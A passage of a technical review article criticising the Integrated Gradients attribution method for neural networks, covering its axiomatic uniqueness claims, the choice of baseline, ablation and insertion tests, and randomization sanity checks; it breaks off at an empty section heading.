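# Criticisms of Integrated Gradients: axioms, baselines and faithfulness

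## How Integrated Gradients works and whether its axioms single it out

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. Given an input, such as a photograph, and an output, such as the network's score for "dog", IG assigns each input feature a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. The list of these numbers is called an attribution. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the numbers displayed as an image form a saliency map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and applied it to photographs, retinal scans, questions, translations and molecules.

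IG stands out among attribution methods for the argument behind it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, trace its theoretical appeal to three claims: IG satisfies a set of desirable axioms, rival methods violate at least one of them, and only methods of IG's general form can satisfy them all. Critics have disputed the last claim on mathematical grounds. They have also questioned the reference input IG needs, whether its attribution maps depend on what a network has learned, and what users may conclude from those maps.

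### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes a little. In a linear model, practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Multiplying gradients by feature values is the obvious analogue for a deep network, but it fails wherever the output has levelled off.

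Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline, or reference input, is x = 0, the outputs differ by 1, and only x can have caused the difference. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so an attribution based on that gradient gives x no credit.

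IG instead collects the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the network's output as a function of its input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the input multiplier in front of it is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

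A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 percent, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. For images, they used a black picture as the baseline to represent the absence of any object, a choice that has been contentious.

### Why axioms, and which ones

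One could judge an attribution method by experiment. An ablation test, for instance, alters the pixels that the method ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. But altered images can look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test counts how much of the attribution lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object, which penalizes a method for correctly reporting that the network relied on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of unnatural data. So they wrote down what any attribution should satisfy:

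- Sensitivity (a): if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), which economists call the dummy axiom: a feature on which the function does not depend receives zero.
- Implementation Invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them.
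- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

The axioms rule out some competing methods. Plain gradients violate Sensitivity (a). DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation avoid the problem of zero gradients in flat regions by using large discrete steps instead of slopes. But the chain rule does not hold for such steps, so the result can depend on how a network breaks its computation into layers, which violates Implementation Invariance.

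IG satisfies completeness. Over any short stretch of the line, the change in output equals the sum, over features, of slope times movement, and adding up the stretches gives the whole change. However, the published proof had a gap because it assumed only that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed to Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1.

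Their repair requires the function to have a bounded slope, which is true of common networks, and to be differentiable at almost every point on the path. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0,0) to (1,1). The two features are equal all along this line, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and IG is undefined. This rarely happens with real inputs, and the repair otherwise leaves the method unchanged.

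### The two steps of the uniqueness claim

Saying that Integrated Gradients satisfies a list of axioms is a weaker claim than saying it is the only method that does. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the stronger claim in two steps.

They first considered a broader class of attribution methods, called path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input. At each step along the path, a feature's credit is its gradient times its change in value. IG uses a straight path. They then claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity (b), Linearity and Completeness. Their proof relied on a theorem from economics in Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). In a cost-sharing problem, several agents place demands on a common project and must split the bill. Agents correspond to features,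 demands to feature values, the total cost to the network's output, and zero demand to the baseline. Friedman showed that additive ways of splitting the bill are sums of path methods. In cost-sharing terms, IG is the Aumann-Shapley method, which economists have known since 1974.

The remaining step is to choose one path. Suppose F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). If x₁ is on the horizontal axis, the credit to x₁ is the area under the path and the credit to x₂ is the area above it, within the unit square. A path that stays to one side of the diagonal gives the two features unequal credit, although they play identical roles. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from this kind of example that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

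Both steps turned out to be false as stated.

### Networks do not behave like costs

Lundstrom and colleagues re-examined the conditions of Friedman's theorem. The theorem covers smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall as demands rise, and it allows only non-negative cost shares, because no one's demand can make the project cheaper. Networks with ReLU or max operations are not smooth everywhere, and a network's output can fall as its inputs rise. Completeness then requires some attributions to be negative, so the rule against negative shares cannot simply carry over. Without that rule, the axioms also allow methods that the theorem does not cover.

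A small variation on their construction shows how. It keeps F = x₁x₂, the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,1), but the path goes once around the unit square before continuing to the input. Only one feature changes on each leg, so that feature receives the whole change in F on that leg.

| Leg of the path | Change in F | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
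| (1,0) to (1,1) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The attributions sum to 1, the change in F, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because the path is the same for every model. A feature with no influence has zero gradient everywhere, so its attribution is zero. The method uses only gradients, which do not depend on how the model is implemented. All four axioms therefore hold, but x₁ has a negative attribution even though F never decreases as x₁ increases. Each further lap in the same direction moves another unit of attribution from x₁ to x₂.

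A monotone path, on which each feature moves only towards its final value, could not produce a negative credit here. Every slope and every movement on such a path is at least zero, so every credit is too, and so is any average of credits over several monotone paths. The looping method therefore lies outside the class that the theorem was supposed to describe. In Lundstrom and colleagues' own example, the input is (1,0) and the path runs through (0,1) and (1,1). The credits are +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, although F is zero at both ends and x₂ finishes where it began.

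The 2017 paper mentions in passing that its paths are monotone, but leaves the word out of the formal definition. Adding it there would rule out the loops but would not save the theorem, which was meant to exclude every rival, including methods that follow no path. Lundstrom and colleagues could only conjecture that every method satisfying the four axioms is an average over paths of bounded length. Non-monotone paths can also arise when researchers extend IG to neurons inside a network, because a neuron's activation may rise and fall on the way from baseline to input.

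Their repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions whenever the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. The proof takes any smooth function and adds a linear one steep enough that the sum never falls along such paths. The new axiom guarantees non-negative attributions for the sum, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. Linearity then makes it possible to subtract the linear part, which shows that the method is always an average of monotone path methods. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max operations as long as the paths spend almost no time at points where the network isn't differentiable. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same flaw in two uniqueness claims from 2020 and fixed both with the same axiom.

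### Symmetry does not force a straight line

The repaired theorem still allows every monotone path and every average of such paths, so only the symmetry axiom is left to single out Integrated Gradients. Lerma and Lucas found a loophole in that axiom's wording. It applies only when the two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. In that case the path must keep them equal to each other. For all other pairs of baseline and input, the axiom doesn't constrain the path, which may bend.

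Lerma and Lucas built a path with an extra curved term that vanishes whenever the symmetry axiom applies. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line, which remains the simplest path that satisfies the axiom. Still, the choice of path can change the attributions a lot. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, devised another such path, in which each feature moves in proportion to time raised to the square of the distance it has to cover. For F = x₁x₂, baseline (0,0) and input (1, 1/2), IG splits the output of 1/2 evenly, giving 0.25 to each feature. The curved path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, and it also satisfies the symmetry axiom.

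Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that a stronger version of symmetry also fails to single out Integrated Gradients. The 2023 preprint of their paper shows that a method can satisfy it while using a different path for one pair of baseline and input and for its mirror image, and straight paths everywhere else. Adding affine scale invariance rules out such exceptions. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. If every feature differs from its baseline, rescaling can make all features run from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features and forces a straight path, which remains straight after scaling back.

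The same paper collects other routes to IG, which trade one set of assumptions for another.

| Methods under comparison | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Those using one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, Linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, Linearity, Sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for networks with ReLU) |
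| All methods with a baseline, for analytic (very smooth) functions | A set rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's credit is proportional to its value. This is plainly fair for investors who pay into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model. Symmetric monotonicity compares features across models. If, at every point, one model responds to a feature no more strongly than another model responds to some other feature, then the first feature's credit per unit of change must be no larger than the second's.

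These theorems are sound, and they make the case for IG's uniqueness stronger than it was in 2017. But the axioms that now single out IG are less familiar than completeness or Sensitivity, and easier for a user to reject.

### Stability, which no axiom requires

These axioms do not require similar inputs to receive similar attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG attributions can change discontinuously when the function is not differentiable everywhere. Their example is |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0,0). The attributions are −1 and 1.01 at the input (1, 1.01), and 1 and −0.99 at (1, 0.99). Each feature's attribution changes sign, although the output is 0.01 at both inputs.

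For functions whose gradient varies smoothly, the same theorem limits how fast IG can change, based on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope varies. The guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks, so IG can jump for them, but this doesn't show how often it jumps for trained networks on ordinary data.

### The rival that satisfied the original axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues knew of one method other than IG that met all their axioms. This was Shapley-Shubik, the cost-sharing rule behind the popular SHAP method. It switches features from baseline value to input value one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages the changes over every possible order. It is therefore an average of many path methods, and the 2017 uniqueness theorem excludes it only because the theorem is limited to single paths.

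IG and Shapley-Shubik can give different attributions, as they do for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it alone determines the output, and IG gives (1, 0). Shapley-Shubik switches the features to their input values one at a time. The first switch changes nothing because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1, so the feature switched second gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2). Either answer is defensible, since x₁ was the bottleneck but the output would have been zero without x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

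Their other objections to Shapley-Shubik were practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all, and evaluating even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The method also feeds the network mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data. These are reasons to avoid the method in some applications, but they are irrelevant to which division of credit is right.

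The newer axioms do distinguish IG from Shapley-Shubik. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1,3), with baseline (0,0), the output is 64. IG attributes 16 to the first feature and 48 to the second, in proportion to their values. Shapley-Shubik attributes 19 and 45, which breaks proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more lopsided example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, where both features rise from a baseline of 0 to 2. Shapley-Shubik splits the credit equally, while IG gives the first feature 100/101 of it. They find IG's split more equitable, but this won't persuade someone who thinks both factors were equally indispensable.

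### What the repaired theorems take for granted

Every characterization that assumes Linearity also rules out paths that adapt to the model. If two networks use different paths, the attributions of their sum will in general not be the sum of their attributions. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, nevertheless let the path depend on the model to reduce noise, and report saliency maps that match the model's prediction better. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can misattribute, and instead follow geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space. The 2017 axioms are still the standard checklist for such methods, but satisfying all of them is no longer required. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, checks each one and explains why its method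 does not satisfy one of them.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a similar position. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and interpret their axioms as identifying the contexts in which IG is preferable.

The theorems also assume that a baseline has already been chosen. They hold whether it is a black image, a white image or random noise, so they provide no basis for choosing among them, even though the choice can change every number in the attribution.

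## What the baseline stands for and how to choose it

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the baseline by analogy with blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They wanted the baseline to contain no signal, and they wanted the network's score there to be near zero so that users can read the attributions as a division of the whole score.

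A baseline needs more than a near-zero score, because adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that mislead a network, can also score near zero. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed with that photograph as the baseline could reflect the microscope as well as the elephant.

Sundararajan and colleagues thought that an image of pure noise would meet these conditions too, but that their black image might show edges more cleanly. For language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, they used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with values near zero, so all zeros is the limiting case of unimportance.

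### Why absence is hard to define

Researchers call the absence of a feature missingness. The concept is clear in game theory, where a player is either in or out of a coalition and the game has a value in both cases. Most machine-learning models cannot leave a feature out. An image network needs a number for every pixel, and any number represents a colour rather than a missing pixel.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate the problem with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is recorded as 0, which would be fatal, and the baseline is also 0. IG multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is zero here, so it attributes none of the model's prediction to blood sugar. Similarly, a black baseline gives zero attribution to the black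 parts of a killer whale. This is the right result if the baseline value really means that the feature is missing, but black skin is part of what a killer whale looks like.

Zero can be an even less suitable baseline for categorical features. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature coded 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is itself one of the categories.

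A two-pixel image shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and let the model be f = (1 − x₁) + x₂, so the output rises when the first pixel gets darker or the second gets brighter. For the input (0,1), the output is 2.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
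| Grey (½,½) | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Negative of the input (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The black and white baselines lead to completely different conclusions about which pixel mattered. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, the change in output, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. Requiring a near-zero score would favour the last baseline, but that image is the photographic negative of the input and still contains signal.

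### Alternatives to a single colour

Any single-colour baseline has the killer-whale problem of giving no credit to pixels that match it, so Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives. Their maximum distance baseline moves each pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its actual value, as the negative does in the example. No pixel matches its baseline value, so none automatically gets zero credit. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent missingness.

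A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people think of as missing detail, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. This baseline therefore tends to give little credit to smooth areas and more to edges and fine textures.

Random noise avoids this bias. The uniform baseline draws each pixel at random from the valid range, and the Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the input image. In both cases, some baseline pixels are close to the input's values by chance. IG gives these pixels almost no credit, which leaves random specks in the saliency map. If the noise is small, the original image also remains visible in the Gaussian baseline.

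Averaging over many random baselines removes the specks. It also changes the meaning of missingness: an unknown pixel is no longer assumed to be black, but could have any value from some distribution D. Erion and colleagues named this method expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from D and over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, a program picks a baseline and a random point on the line between the baseline and the input, computes the product in square brackets, and averages the results over many draws. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. If every shade is equally likely in the two-pixel example, each pixel receives ½.

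D is usually the training data. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in real images but not in independent noise. Sturmfels and colleagues also point out that supervised learning already assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. But expected gradients need more samples than IG to converge, and the user has to choose a distribution instead of an image.

### Can tests settle the choice?

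Judging attribution maps by eye is an unreliable way to compare baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. In each image, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encoded the correct answer. An edge detector that did not use the network at all produced a convincing map by tracing the digits, while expected gradients highlighted the patch. The researchers then removed the patch and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

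They also ran ablation tests on Inception V4, an image classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified images and 500 samples for each attribution. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a mean value or a blurred version. The training-data and uniform baselines outperformed most of the others, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test used blurring. In another test, they replaced a box around the centre of each map. All the baselines performed similarly, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

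Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. Single-colour baselines need fewer samples to converge, so giving every method 500 samples may not be a fair comparison. The earlier objection that altered images are unfamiliar to the network also applies to these tests. IG has a similar weakness, since it computes gradients on blends of the baseline and the input.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on altered images, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But if two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, a retrained network can use the other instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and a correct attribution would look wrong.

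Haug and colleagues used ablation tests on five tabular datasets, including credit card transactions and spam emails, to compare baselines for IG and three other attribution methods. No baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise, which had done well on images, and the maximum distance baseline often did little better than a random ranking. Haug and colleagues suggest that both baselines can produce values unlike any real record. A baseline's success on images is therefore weak evidence for using it on other data.

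### Ablation tests need a baseline too

A tester who removes a pixel has to replace it with something. In the two-pixel example, replacing a pixel with black lowers the output only for x₂, while replacing it with white lowers the output only for x₁. IG therefore scores better on each test when its baseline is the same color as the replacement pixels.

This is true of linear models in general. If pixel i has weight wᵢ, replacing its value xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which equals IG's attribution with baseline b. Choosing a baseline with a test that replaces pixels in this way is circular.

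In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of replacement for deleted pixels affects comparisons between attribution methods. They used the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first. They proved that, for a linear model, IG with a zero baseline gets the best possible score when the replacement value is zero. They also concluded that plain gradients do best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, but that proof has the order reversed. Such noise raises the output at pixels with positive weights, so the output stays lowest if the tester starts with the most negative weights. The choice of replacement still affects the comparison, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights, while under zero replacement it also depends on the pixel values.

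They also found this dependence in experiments on ResNet50, a trained image classifier. They compared more than 15 attribution methods using 11 kinds of replacement, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement.

Rankings were more stable on the insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. But on average 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. The test may therefore mostly measure how quickly a method makes the image resemble the training data again.

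Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes information without making the image unfamiliar, but none of the 11 did both well. ResNet50 assigned confident object labels to most of the replacement images they checked, so a network can apparently detect objects in an image that looks empty to a person.

One proposal was to generate a blank image for each network by searching for an image that brings the activity just before the network's last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but the resulting images varied greatly between networks, so an image that is blank for one network may not be blank for another.

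### A network with a known background

Testers can avoid some of these problems by building a network whose workings they already know. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours and reported the most common colour. The images contained coloured patches on a background with red, green and blue values of (20,20,20). Every patch pixel affected the output, while the background did not.

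Zhang and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1 on how much of its attribution fell on the patches and how fully it covered them, with 0.5 as the pass mark. IG passed with the correct baseline, (20,20,20), and failed with the common default, (0,0,0), although both colours look almost black.

This success is partly guaranteed by the method, because the correct baseline makes the input multiplier zero at every background pixel, so the background cannot receive any credit. The failure is more informative because it shows that a small error in the baseline can spoil the map. But ordinary photographs have no known background colour to use as the baseline.

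Zhang and colleagues also used the artificial network to check how well insertion and deletion tests rank attribution methods. The correlation between each test's ranking and the correct one, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47.

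### Different baselines for different questions

Some researchers reply that no single baseline is correct, because the baseline determines which comparison the attributions explain. In the two-pixel example, the output is higher than for a black image because the second pixel is bright, and higher than for a white image because the first pixel is dark. Both explanations are correct, and Integrated Gradients gives the first with a black baseline and the second with a white one.

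Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, see the need to specify a baseline as a possible advantage for explaining AI models of weather and climate, because it makes explicit which question the explanation answers. A weather model has no input that represents "no weather", but a forecaster could use the average for the time of year as the baseline to ask why tomorrow will be unusual. Using another forecast as the baseline would instead show why the two forecasts differ.

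Higgs and colleagues tested attribution methods on a network trained to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a classic model of chaos with three variables. IG and Shapley values gave similar attributions when both used the system's average state as the baseline. This suggests that some disagreements between methods arise because they use different baselines and so measure different things, although a three-variable system is an easy case. They also warn that a system may never reach its average state.

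The reply is convincing when users can say what their baseline means. Someone who uses a black image out of habit may get a correct answer to a different question from the one they meant to ask. Whoever chooses the baseline can also influence the attributions. A feature receives no credit if its baseline value equals its actual value, so a company defending its model could choose a baseline that hides the model's reliance on an embarrassing feature.

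### Comparing a patient with a healthy version

Doctors usually want to know why a scan looks diseased rather than healthy. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore argue that a medical baseline should be a plausible scan that closely resembles the patient's but lacks signs of the disease. They call this semantic missingness. It matters most when the sign of disease is that something normal is missing. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing, and a zero baseline gives these values little or no attribution.

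Geiger and colleagues used generative models to produce a healthy version of each scan and used it as the baseline for ordinary IG. They compared the attribution maps with regions annotators had marked as diseased. The table gives the average share of attribution that fell outside those regions, so lower is better. The last column shows the best result among their generated baselines.

| Data | Zero baseline | Blurred baseline | Expected gradients | Generated healthy version |
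|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal pressure | 85% | 89% | 83% | 72% |
| Chest X-ray | 92% | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Brain MRI | 65% | 81% | 75% | 60% |

The generated baselines did best on all three datasets, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked regions. A healthy version of the same scan also worked better than scans of other healthy people. Averaging over 50 scans of other healthy people put 82, 92 and 74 percent of the attribution outside the marked regions on the three datasets.

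An attribution can agree with annotators and still be unfaithful to the classifier. If the healthy version differs from the scan only inside the diseased region, IG can assign credit only there, whatever else the classifier relies on. For example, if a classifier has learned to use a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and the healthy version leaves that label unchanged, IG would give the label no credit.

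One of the paper's checks leaves this possibility open. Geiger and colleagues deleted all attribution outside the marked regions from the zero-baseline maps. If the classifiers relied mainly on those regions, the edited maps should have done well in ablation tests, but they did not do so consistently. The classifiers may have used other parts of the scans, or the altered scans may have been too unfamiliar to them. The results also changed with the replacement value, and Geiger and colleagues decided not to use ablation tests to measure whether attribution was medically meaningful.

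Their method lets users ask a clearer medical question than a black image does, but users must still choose a generative model and decide what counts as healthy. The generated scans were least convincing for chest X-rays, where the improvement over the blurred baseline was also small.

### Choosing a prediction instead of an image

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of information by the network's output instead of its input, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the actual image, changes it in small steps that bring the prediction closer to equal probabilities, and adds up the gradients along the way. The image at the end of this path is the baseline, so the user does not pick one.

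Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. One of their measures was a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the attributions' sizes match changes in the network's confidence. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On Inception-v3, for instance, it scored 0.761, while IG scored 0.673.

BlurIG, which follows a path of increasingly blurred images, scored best on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests. These tests also used blurring to remove pixels, which Martino and Tschiatschek suggest may have helped BlurIG. FRInGe's best results come from the same blurring procedure, so they may also depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

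Defining absence by the network's output raises the same problem as the altered microscope, because tiny changes to an image can make a network uncertain while the object remains plainly visible. FRInGe therefore includes penalties that keep the changes smooth. Versions without them scored lower on the main insertion measure for all six networks.

Users still have to set the smoothing strength and the maximum step size, the two settings that affected performance most. Limiting the step size usually made the attributions sum more accurately to the change in output, but left the final prediction further from the reference. Users can also choose the reference. They can use equal probabilities to explain why the network favoured any class at all, or a reference that favours "wolf" to explain why it chose "husky" instead.

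## Whether the maps depend on what the network learned

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers erases that learning, so attributions that depend on it should change too. Randomization tests check this by comparing the attributions for a trained network with those for a randomized one. IG's results on these tests have been mixed, and researchers disagree about how much this is due to flaws in the method and how much to flaws in the tests.

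### The first test and the reply from IG's authors

The dispute began in early 2018 with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They replaced a network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. For several attribution methods, including IG, the maps from the randomized networks looked much like the trained network's and were also similar by numerical measures. The researchers suspected that the maps mostly reflected the network's lowest layers, which its architecture strongly shapes.

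Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), published a short response that June, re-examining the results for IG on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The workshop paper had measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares how two lists rank the same items. It had also dropped the signs of the attributions and used a black baseline. With that baseline, IG gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the network's weights are, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

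A ten-pixel image shows what these shared zeros do. Suppose eight pixels are black, and two networks give the other two pixels attributions of 1 and 2, but in opposite order. In both lists, the eight zeros tie for ranks 1 to 8, so each gets the average rank of 4.5, and the other pixels get ranks 9 and 10. The mean rank is 5.5, which puts the zeros 1 below it and the others 3.5 and 4.5 above it. The Spearman correlation is then

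(8 × 1 + 2 × 3.5 × 4.5) / (8 × 1 + 3.5² + 4.5²) = 39.5 / 40.5 ≈ 0.975

The two networks' attributions differ completely at the only two pixels where they could differ, yet the correlation is almost perfect. Taking absolute values can hide even more disagreement. If the attributions were really 1 and −2 for one network and −2 and 1 for the other, the signed correlation would be −1, but the correlation between absolute values would be 0.975.

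Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images, with and without these two choices.

| What they compared | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the input multiplier. With a black baseline, the multiplier is the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large attributions from any network. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors, the correlation between the results averaged 0.424. The maps from the trained and random networks were therefore about as similar as the products of one image and two random vectors.

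The signed correlation of 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that satisfies Linearity would average zero over many random output layers. A class score is a weighted sum of the activity in the last hidden layer, and a random output layer is as likely to have one set of weights as the same set with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs of the weights reverses the sign of the score and, by Linearity, of every attribution, so a correlation of 0.6 becomes −0.6. Even a method that multiplied an edge detector's output by the class score would average zero, although it would draw the same edges every time.

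Sundararajan and Taly's pictures are better evidence, because they show that the pattern within a digit changes. The attributions for different parts of a handwritten 8 switched between positive and negative as the randomization went on. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while those of the random networks looked disjointed. The random networks' attributions also summed to almost zero, as completeness requires when a network barely distinguishes the digit from a black image. The pictures did not show this drop because Sundararajan and Taly had rescaled each one to the full range of brightness.

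### What the larger study concluded

Later in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues expanded the workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which addressed the reply and reported results with and without signs. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing.

They ran two kinds of test. In the weight test, they randomized the network's weights, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time. In the label test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

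IG's maps for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights. The maps also still resembled the originals by two measures of image similarity and by the rank correlation of absolute values. But when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the label test, many attributions also changed sign, but the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

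Their conclusions differed by method.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Pass |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activity by gradients | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative gradients on the way back through the network | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | Fail |
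| IG and gradient × input | Multiply gradients by the input or its change from the baseline | Maps look similar, but signed rankings change |

On the code page for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo later corrected the result for Guided Backpropagation. The method's maps do change when the lower layers are random, but the map from a fully random network still closely resembles the input.

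Some later papers simplify the result for IG. For example, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes IG as failing on images. Adebayo and colleagues did not put IG among the failures in their 2018 study, and they agreed with Sundararajan and Taly that the signed numbers change. The two groups still disagreed about how much the picture matters. Adebayo and colleagues argued that a property such as completeness does not affect how people perceive a map. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the pictures instead of the numbers, and that carelessly made pictures can lose information.

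### Why the input shows through

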